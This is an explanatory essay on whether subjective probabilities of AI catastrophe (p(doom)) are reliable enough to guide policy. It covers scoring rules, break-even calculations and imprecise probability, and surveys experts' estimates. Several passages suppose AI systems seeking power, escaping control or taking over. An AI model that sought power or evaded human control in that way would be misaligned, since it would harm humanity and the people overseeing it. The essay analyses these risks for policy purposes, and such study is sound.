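# Whether subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe are reliable enough to guide policy

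## What a probability of AI catastrophe is and how it enters policy

In September 2026 a public argument broke out over how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Shendruk (2026) replied in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a figure is "a hunch with a percent sign".

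A government that hears a probability of AI catastrophe like Hubinger's has to decide how much to rely on it. Costly rules for AI companies may depend on that number, and other advisers will offer numbers many times smaller. Whether such probabilities are reliable enough to guide policy depends on what kind of number they are and what the government intends to do with them.

Researchers informally call the probability of AI catastrophe p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as the subjective probability that AI will cause an existentially catastrophic outcome, which usually includes human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilisation. It adds that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* includes estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's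 chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no number but thinks doom from AI is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Reports of these estimates can get details wrong. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

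### What the number expresses

Some probabilities are frequencies. An insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year has counted accidents among many similar drivers. Nobody can count AI extinctions, because none has happened and nobody would survive one to record it. Every p(doom) is therefore a subjective probability, also called a credence, which expresses how strongly a person expects something. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability expects it as strongly as they would expect to draw the only red ball from an urn of ten. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that risk analysts use subjective probabilities when frequencies cannot express their uncertainty. The assessor may draw on statistics, models, theory or direct experience, and revises the number as evidence comes in. Readers therefore cannot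 tell from the number alone whether a subjective probability has a good basis or hardly any.

The same probability can also reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the uncertainty about heads is aleatory, meaning that it comes from randomness and studying the coin won't remove it. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the uncertainty is epistemic, a lack of knowledge that one look would end. The probability of heads is 50% in both cases. Much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe resembles the uncertainty about the covered coin. Nobody yet knows whether today's training methods can keep a system far more capable than people under control, and a good answer could move an estimate of 10% close to zero or well above 50%.

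The economist Frank Knight doubted that every unknown outcome has a measurable probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for cases where the probability can be measured, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases. A champagne maker, for example, cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can book the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty", now usually called Knightian uncertainty, for situations too unlike others to be grouped with them. He held that these have no measurable probability, although people still form estimates and act on them. If Knight was right, Hubinger's 10% describes only his state of mind.

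Planners use the related term "deep uncertainty" when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values. AI catastrophe fits this description, at least on the probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together specialists and superforecasters, who had top records in earlier tournaments on short-term questions. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

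### How forecasts earn trust

In fields with plenty of outcomes, people can trust a forecaster's track record without an explanation of how the forecaster reached each probability. The basic test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 of them occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for planning because they don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

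Scoring rules measure both qualities together. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. A forecaster who believes 10% can expect an average score of 0.09 by saying so, against 0.10 for saying 0% and 0.13 for saying 30%, and so has no reason to state a different number. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty is infinite if an event occurs that the forecaster had called impossible.

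All of these tests need outcomes. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term superforecaster, dealt with vague predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans. Tetlock is now part of a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters also predict smaller AI disasters, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size, which might provide some evidence about larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

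### Three uses of a figure

A probability guides action when someone combines it with what is at stake. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. The mathematician Gowers (2026) uses this reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to argue that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This figure treats 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point, so it equals a thousandth of the world's population whatever the original risk was. If the work instead removed 0.1% *of* a 10% risk, the expected saving would be about 820,000 lives, and fewer if the original risk were lower. A government needs to know which kind of reduction its experts mean before it argues about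 p(doom).

Governments can use a probability in calculations, as a signal that a risk deserves attention, or as a threshold that triggers a rule. These uses require different kinds of reliability.

A probability can be imprecise and still signal that AI risk deserves priority. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of these forecasts in policy, but they accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would be high enough to make the issue a top priority for society. An estimate of 5% or 20% would serve that purpose equally well. The XPT offers some evidence that people can agree on priorities despite large disagreements about probabilities. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to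 divide an extra $10,000 among efforts against existential risks. A signal may not need a number either. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, joined the September debate by warning of "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

A stated probability works as a signal only if the speaker is sincere and the listener takes it as the speaker meant it, and neither is certain here. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Axios notes that people inside an AI laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft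 a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was by then convening a briefing for senators on AI's dangers. False alarms also do harm, because attention is limited. Harford lists nuclear war, pandemics and financial meltdown among the dangers that talk of AI doom distracts from.

Thresholds require more reliable estimates, because a duty applies above a fixed level of risk and lapses below it. Two competent assessors should therefore agree on whether the risk exceeds that level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper describes estimates of AI risk as still highly unreliable and notes that a threshold may tempt companies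 to produce artificially low ones. It recommends letting risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do and are easier for evaluators to check. If the estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a more direct role.

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks but set no numerical probability for them. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the laws define these as risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. For misuse of AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the paper proposes thresholds based on expected harm, which would require estimating probabilities. Its method estimates them for each scenario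 and separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would occur without it.

A probability used in a cost-benefit calculation has to be roughly the right size, but how accurate it must be depends on how close it is to the threshold at which the decision changes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs the economic gains from transformative AI against the chance of extinction. If the danger comes all at once, when AI takes over, the planner accepts it only if its probability is below 0.28%. The AI experts' median in the XPT was 3%, so the planner would refuse even if they had overstated the risk tenfold. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% also leads to refusal, but the planner would accept if the true risk were a little over a quarter lower. The superforecasters' figure therefore leaves less room for error, though it may well be the more accurate of the two.

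### A rule that costs $200 billion

Suppose a government is considering a rule for AI developers that would cost $200 billion in total. Its analysts think the rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 3% to 2.7%. They estimate that the catastrophe would cause a loss of about $4,400 trillion, most of which is the monetary value assigned to the lives lost.

One adviser uses the superforecasters' 0.38% as the probability of catastrophe, and another uses the AI experts' 3%. A survey that asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages yielded 1 in 30 million. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the public survey asked about extinction from any cause and, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), estimates with different time horizons or criteria for the outcome cannot be combined directly. For this example, we assume that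 each figure covers the risk the rule applies to.

| Probability of catastrophe | Reduction from the rule | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 percentage points | about $13 trillion |
| 0.38% | 0.038 percentage points | about $1.7 trillion |
| 1 in 30 million | 1 in 300 million | about $15 million |

The two advisers' estimates differ by a factor of eight, but the government doesn't need to settle the disagreement, because the rule's benefits are many times its cost under either estimate. If the probability is 1 in 30 million, the rule returns less than a hundredth of a cent for each dollar spent. The choice therefore depends on whether the 1 in 30 million estimate deserves any credence, and whether the two larger estimates deserve more.

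People disagree about how useful such figures are. Some find them informative. Karger and colleagues stress that forecasting tournaments could inform high-stakes debates, but acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with unprecedented events. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the forecasts far too unreliable for policy and "in fact highly misleading", though they don't object to them as an academic exercise. Others would replace the single number with a range. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, an evaluator puts the chance that an AI model produces inaccurate information between 25% (the chance of two heads in two coin tosses) and 50% (the chance of one head in one toss), instead of at 40%.

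Some people want decisions that do not depend on the probability. Harford comes close to this view, and retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s, in millions of instructions per second, but had neglected to think about what form the computers would take. They could not have learned, even from a perfect forecast of demand, that many customers would want laptops and game consoles.

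## Establish what the stated figure estimates

The comparison of the advisers' figures assumed that each one covered the risk the rule applies to. With a real p(doom), this has to be checked first, because people use the term for many different probabilities. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after someone builds either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches human abilities, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. It counts about ten more. People who disagree about one of these probabilities may be disagreeing about whether language models can lead to AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align with human aims.

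### Outcome, period and cause

"Doom" covers several outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse (people may survive but can never restore a viable civilisation), and permanent disempowerment (humanity loses all meaningful influence over its future). Disempowered people might still live and even prosper. Other definitions require only mass death. The largest disaster in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook is the loss of 10% of the world's population, over 800 million people. Humanity could survive that and perhaps recover.

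A reader's comment under King's post shows how this causes confusion. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction, although he thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and is willing to accept it in order to build AI. Alice's figure is 18 times Bob's, yet they expect much the same future. They disagree about whether that future is acceptable, but neither can tell this from the other's figure.

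The period matters as much, since a longer period can only raise the probability. Coxon wrote in September that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away. Hubinger's 10% was for the next ten years. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the indefinite future.

Some figures include causes other than AI. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, and AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that. Other figures cover only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) considers only AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend. In a note added in 2022, he put the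 chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. This estimate leaves out other dangers, such as terrorists using an obedient AI to design a pathogen, so his probability for all AI catastrophes should be at least as high. A government needs to know which causes a figure covers because its policies work on particular causes. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop the terrorists but would do little about a power-seeking AI.

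### One view, several figures

Some experts estimate the probability of catastrophe assuming that someone builds advanced AI, while others also account for the chance that nobody does. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds advanced AI by 2100 and, if so, a 20% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by then. The probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI by 2100 is then 50% of 20%, or 10%. Any risk from less advanced AI would add to this.

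The adviser could also state the risk per year. About 74 years remain until the end of 2100. If the risk were the same in each of them, the chance of getting through one year would be the 74th root of 0.9, which is about 0.9986. The average annual risk is therefore about 0.14%, or 1 in 700. Over ten years it adds up to about 1.4%. If the adviser also thinks that half of all existential catastrophes would be extinctions, the same view produces at least five figures:

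| What the adviser reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if someone builds advanced AI | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe from advanced AI by 2100 | 10% |
| Human extinction from advanced AI by 2100 | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe in the next ten years, at a constant risk | 1.4% |
| Existential catastrophe in an average year | 0.14% |

Two people who share this view could therefore honestly report 20% and 5%, or 20% and 1.4%. An analyst who used the 20% in the calculation for the $200 billion rule, without allowing for the chance that nobody builds advanced AI, would double the rule's apparent benefit.

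People can also report the same figure and hold very different views. A 10% risk spread evenly over the next decade is about 1% a year, more than seven times the annual risk in the example. The constant rate is a simplification, because the danger is presumably low until advanced AI exists and higher afterwards. An expert who expects such systems in the 2030s might place most of a 10% risk by 2100 in the next 15 years, but readers couldn't tell this from the 10% alone.

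### The missing baseline

A forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe already allows for what people will do to prevent one, so it can't show how much prevention would reduce the risk. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 1% if they respond well, and is 95% sure that they will respond well. The expert's overall probability is just under 2%. A minister who hears "2%" may decide that the danger is too small to need a response, but doing nothing would raise it to 20%. A high figure can mislead in the other direction, because an expert who says 20% may also think that no law would make any difference.

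Some published estimates do allow for action against the risk. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the existential risk from AI this century at 10%, a figure that reflects his expectation that humanity will make serious efforts to reduce it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that the risk would probably be far higher without any effort to align AI. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a figure of around 80%, and explains that most of the remaining 20% is the chance that the US government prevents anyone in the world from creating superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. On this view, the outcome depends almost entirely on the government's decision, because the risk is close to 100% without such action and much lower with it. A government that heard only the 80% figure might think its decision hardly mattered.

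The baseline is easy to define for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody deflects it, and compare this with the chance if a deflection mission goes ahead. If the chance with the mission is close to zero, that is not a reason to cancel it. The baseline is harder to define for climate change because people cause it, but researchers can still compare a future without further climate policy with one in which governments cut emissions.

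AI has no such natural baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI and no risk from it. It is also unrealistic to imagine companies making AI more capable while doing nothing about safety. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product, so companies would do some work on control for commercial reasons alone. How much they would do is uncertain, since a company can profit from a model that is reliable in ordinary use without knowing how it would behave if it became far more capable than people.

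A government can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for the probability of catastrophe with and without a particular rule. It doesn't need to know how dangerous AI would be with no safety work. In the earlier example, the analysts thought the rule would cut the risk from 3% to 2.7%. If the experts had assumed that governments would adopt the rule, 3% would be the risk with it, and the risk without it would be about 3.3%. The expected benefit would then be about $15 trillion instead of $13 trillion, which would not change the decision. The baseline matters much more when the response is large, as with a ban on superintelligence.

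Forecasts can also change what people do. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Private forecasters can usually ignore this effect because their actions are unlikely to change the risk much. But a government that forecasts its own conduct is predicting a choice it still has to make.

### What public figures have said

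The best-known figures leave most of these choices open. Hubinger's comes from a post of his that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. Hinton's comes from a Guardian interview, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). LeCun's comes from a 2023 post of his that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites. Axios reported the figures for Amodei, Musk and Yampolskiy.

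| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | human extinction | coming decades |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | a catastrophic outcome | none given |
| Elon Musk | around 20% | none given | none given |
| Yann LeCun | below 1% | none given | none given |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | none given | none given |

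None of these statements includes a baseline. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, but he did not say whether his 10% assumes that someone will find one. LeCun's more recent comparison with a nuclear holocaust sets an upper limit only for readers who already have a probability for nuclear holocaust. Some insiders decline to give a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probabilities for "literal extinction" but saw several ways in which AI could go badly for humanity.

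People also disagree about what counts as a high figure. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave about 15% and presented it as an optimist's answer. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable". According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he also told the BBC that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, a criticism that would also apply to LeCun's figure.

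The period Hinton has in mind has changed more than his probability. In 2023 he gave AI about a 10% chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity. In the BBC interview he said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. If his 10% once covered 40 years and now covers ten, the average annual risk has risen fourfold even though the figure is unchanged. But a month after the interview he was again speaking of the coming decades.

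Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research. Hinton answered in the Guardian interview that he was only trying to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, not making a prediction. By comparison, he said, nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. He therefore means his figure as a warning, and a government that used it in a cost-benefit calculation would be relying on it more than he intends.

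*In partial defence of p(doom)* credits Hinton with a much higher figure, above 50%. Hinton explained the difference in 2024, saying that his own impression was above 50% but that he usually gave 10% to 20% out of regard for colleagues who thought the risk was lower. Someone who can consult only one expert should probably prefer the figure that takes other opinions into account. Someone who is averaging many experts needs each one's own estimate, or the same opinions will be counted several times. If one expert estimates the risk at 50% and another at 5%, the average is 27.5%. If the first moves to 15% out of respect for the second, the average drops to 10%, although neither has learned anything new about AI.

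### Whether to ask for a number at all

King would solve these problems by dropping the term. King objects that it is ambiguous and that it persuades nobody, because most people find explicit probabilities strange and tend to reject both the probability and the claim when the claim is strange too. Campaigners on climate change and nuclear war, King argues, won wide support while leaving most of their probabilities to academic work. King shares Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people use a high p(doom) to show commitment, and adds that the term gives everyone else something easy to attack. King would name the exact event to listeners who understand probability and use ordinary language with others, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

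In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) adds that giving a number implies expertise, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts that people mean different things by the term and does not recommend spreading it, but still defends the question as a useful way to find out where someone stands. An AI company employee who answers 80% already agrees about the danger, so the conversation can move to what they should do about it. Someone who answers below 1% probably doesn't know the arguments. For outsiders, the number shows how worried experts are, which they might never learn from vaguer words, and gives them a reason to ask why.

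The claim that low answers come from uninformed people is doubtful, since the superforecasters in the XPT spent four months on the arguments and still had a median of 0.38%. Their figure shows that they disagree with the author. The question can still separate people whose answers are very far apart. Ordinary changes to the period or the definition of doom couldn't move an answer from 0.1% to 90%, though they may account for the whole gap between 5% and 20%. The eightfold gap between the experts and the superforecasters in the XPT is more informative than most because both groups answered the same question. Precise wording doesn't remove every problem, since AI researchers' survey answers also shift with how the question is put.

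The events of September 2026 give little support to King's side on persuasion. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, in almost the words King recommends, and his post had 24 million views when Zeteo reproduced it. Hubinger's reply, which put a number of 10% on the risk, had 40 million. But views measure attention rather than belief, and Hubinger's job may have drawn as many readers as his number did. The number also gave critics such as Shendruk and Gold something to attack.

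### Questions to ask about a figure

A government that receives a p(doom) can clear up most of the ambiguity by asking the person who offers it:

1. What would have happened to humanity: extinction, mass death, collapse or a permanent loss of control?
2. By what date, and in which years is the risk highest?
3. Does the figure cover misuse of AI as well as AI that escapes control, and does it include any causes other than AI?
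4. Does it assume that someone builds advanced AI? If so, how likely is that, and by when?
5. Which laws and safety efforts does it take for granted?
6. What would the probability be with the proposed policy, and what would it be without it?
7. Is this your own reading of the evidence, or have you adjusted it towards other people's views? If you have, what was it before?

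## Decide whether a single probability is needed at all

Some advisers will not give a probability of AI catastrophe. Jason Wolfe said he did not know his, and a government may prefer to keep such numbers out of its decisions anyway. Defenders of subjective probability reply that this changes little, because anyone who has to act will behave as if they had a number.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the point with a story. Vaden Masrani quotes it in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* but rejects the argument. In the story, NASA tells the president that a saucer-shaped craft will land in the western United States within a day. The president has no model of alien visits, so the president answers that nobody can know whether to alert the military, send linguists or stop an ally from firing a missile at the craft. A real president would probably alert the military and do nothing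 about banana plantations. Alexander concludes that such a president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

### The break-even probability

Anyone can work out the probability of catastrophe that a decision on a costly rule implies. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the rule, *r* the share of that probability that the rule removes, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule lowers the probability by *pr*, so its expected benefit is *prL*. This exceeds the cost when *p* is greater than the break-even probability, *p\** = *C*/(*rL*).

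In the running example, *C* is $200 billion, *r* is a tenth and *L* is $4,400 trillion, so the break-even probability is $200 billion divided by $440 trillion, or about 0.045% (1 in 2,200). A government that compares only expected benefits and costs should adopt the rule if it thinks catastrophe is likelier than that, and otherwise decline it. A minister who does nothing because "nobody can know the probability" makes the same choice as one who is sure it is below 1 in 2,200.

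The formula also shows when disagreement between advisers matters. The table applies it to the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians in the XPT.

| Share of the risk the rule removes | Break-even probability | Choice at 0.38% | Choice at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | 0.045% | adopt | adopt |
| a hundredth | 0.45% | decline | adopt |
| a thousandth | 4.5% | decline | decline |

The two advisers recommend different choices only in the middle row.

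### What a refusal reveals

Working backwards from a decision to a probability is harder. A government that declines the rule may think the danger is small, or it may doubt that the rule would work. Even if it accepts the experts' 3%, it should decline if it thinks the rule would remove less than about 0.15% of the risk. We can infer at most from its refusal that it expects the rule to lower the probability of catastrophe by less than 1 in 22,000.

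Even this inference holds only if the government decides by expected costs and benefits. It might reject a rule that lets inspectors search private computers because it thinks such searches violate people's rights, or because it thinks only the legislature has the authority to impose the rule. Someone could assign these objections a value and add it to *C*, which would raise the break-even probability. But if they choose that value to fit the decision, they learn nothing new from the probability they then infer.

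The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), objects more generally that observers can't tell whether a person's behaviour reveals what that person wants without already knowing something else about their state of mind. The break-even probability is therefore a good test for a government that has agreed to weigh costs against benefits, but it doesn't reliably show what a government believes.

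### Prices that guarantee a loss

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the theory of subjective probability in the 1920s and 1930s, defined a person's probability for an event as the price, as a share of the prize, at which that person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. They argued that people whose prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens.

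Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, so suppose the event is an AI incident that causes at least $1 billion of damage by 2030. An official thinks $30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the incident happens, and $80 is fair for one that pays $100 if it doesn't. A trader sells the official both tickets for $110. Only one will pay out, so the official loses $10 whatever happens. If the official's prices were $30 and $60, the trader would buy both tickets for $90, and the official would again lose $10. The official can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

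This argument gives a reason to make prices consistent, but doesn't show that they are accurate. Prices of $1 and $99 are as safe from the trader as $30 and $70. Masrani objects that the argument applies only to ideally rational agents, who do not exist. That is a good objection to the claim that people already have exact probabilities in their heads, but people who find that their prices guarantee a loss still have a reason to change them.

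The statistician Peter Walley avoided the sure loss without using a single probability, by letting an official set a higher price for selling a ticket than for buying it. Suppose the official would pay at most 10 cents for the $100 ticket on the incident and would sell one for no less than $10. The matching prices for the opposite ticket are $90 to buy and $99.90 to sell. A trader who sells the official both tickets gets at most $90.10 and has to pay out $100, while one who buys both pays at least $109.90 to collect $100. The trader loses money either way, so the official doesn't face a sure loss. The official's two prices for the incident ticket correspond to a range of probabilities from 0.1% to 10%.

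When a price falls between the official's buying and selling prices, the official can decline to trade and lose nothing. A government can't avoid the risk this way, because it still bears all of it if it doesn't adopt the rule. With Walley's prices, a government can be consistent without a single probability, but they don't determine whether it should adopt the rule when the break-even probability falls inside its range.

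### Numbers for events that happen once

Alexander's essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities for events such as a Mars landing before 2050 or the destruction of humanity by AI. One of his arguments is that numbers are clearer than words. An expert who calls a landing "unlikely" might mean 5% or 25%, and space agencies might want to plan differently for each. He also appeals to forecasters' records. If Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, gives a president a 17% chance of being impeached, an oil trader who relies on such numbers will do better over the years than one who picks numbers at random. He suggests that anyone who objects to calling the 17% a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. His own estimate of the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

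The oil trader's success supports using numbers for the kind of question on which Samotsvety has a track record, but nobody has a track record on extinction. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about rockets or presidents, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He thinks someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people find this absurd only because they do know something. They know, for example, that most technologies have not destroyed the world, but that AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

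The 50% is questionable because it depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. A person who knows nothing and considers only extinction and survival would give each 50%. If the same person considered extinction, permanent disempowerment and a future with neither, extinction would get 33%. This does little to weaken Alexander's main argument, since nobody is completely ignorant about AI, but it means that ignorance doesn't give everyone a neutral starting point to adjust from.

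Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much evidence lies behind it. He gives heads 50% for both a fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction, and anyone can ask him how much he knows about each. Ben Chugg and Masrani replied in a podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, that 50% should not mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". Their show notes quote Michael Story, who reports that Dominic Cummings, an adviser in the British government during the pandemic, said some of the most useful material he received was explanations of what was going on, not forecasts. Officials facing an outbreak need to know how the virus spreads and how to prevent it, as well as the likely number of cases.

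Alexander could agree with much of this. He treats a probability as the result of reasoning. Readers who want to know why the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives 20%, he says, should read Bengio's work. A government can ask its advisers for both the number and the explanation.

### Criticising options instead of weighing them

Masrani thinks that people can make decisions without any probabilities. He is a critical rationalist, meaning he holds that knowledge grows when people make guesses and correct their mistakes. He says people should think of several actions and the arguments for each, criticise them as severely as they can until only one action survives, and choose that one. On this account, the president ignores the banana plantations because alerting them would achieve nothing, and doesn't need to compare the odds of an attack with the odds of a request for bananas.

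This method encourages people to invent new options. When a friend asked whether to quit a job, Masrani suggested part-time work or a leave of absence. A government could likewise ask why its rule costs $200 billion, and whether a version that covered only the largest developers would provide most of the benefit. Masrani still accepts expected value as one kind of criticism, valid where the options and outcomes are clear and the decision repeats many times, as in a video game.

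He is right that a good decision often depends more on finding another option than on refining a number. But criticism can't always replace judgments of likelihood. Anyone who says that alerting the plantations would achieve nothing is already assuming that the aliens probably don't want bananas. Criticism can also leave more than one option. Suppose a $20 billion rule and a $200 billion rule both survive criticism, and the more expensive one provides more protection. The legislature eventually has to vote, and whether the extra protection is worth another $180 billion depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

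### Keynes's doubts and Ellsberg's urn

Like critical rationalists and Frank Knight, the economist John Maynard Keynes doubted that every uncertainty can be given a probability. His examples were the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. On such matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

Keynes also distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence about it. New evidence can move the probability up or down, but it always adds weight. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, there is a lot of evidence that the chance of heads on the next toss is about 50%. Someone who knows nothing about a second coin might also put its chance of heads at 50%, but without any evidence. Many people would rather bet on the first coin, though the two probabilities alone give them no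 reason to prefer it.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg showed that this preference is a problem for the standard theory. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays $90 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
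| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. If they were maximising expected value, preferring I would mean they thought the probability of blue was less than a third. Preferring IV would mean they thought the probability of red or yellow was less than two thirds, and so the probability of blue was *more* than a third. No single probability of blue fits both choices, apparently because these people prefer bets with known odds. Someone who tried to infer a p(doom) from a government's policies could likewise get incompatible answers.

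Researchers disagree about whether such preferences are reasonable. They are common in experiments, though some studies find them rarer than textbooks suggest. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain them as a habit from ordinary life, where anyone who offers a bet on unknown odds may know something the other side doesn't. Suspicion is misplaced with an honest experimenter, but a government might reasonably be suspicious when a company estimates the risk of its own model.

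### Sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability is a way to reason with uncertainty like that about the blue marbles. A person who uses it has a set of probabilities in place of a single one. For Ellsberg's urn, every member of the set gives red a third, while the members give blue anything from 0 to two thirds. Joyce compares the set to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion and all the opinions are compatible with the evidence. (Belief and plausibility measures are a related method that also gives two numbers for each event.)

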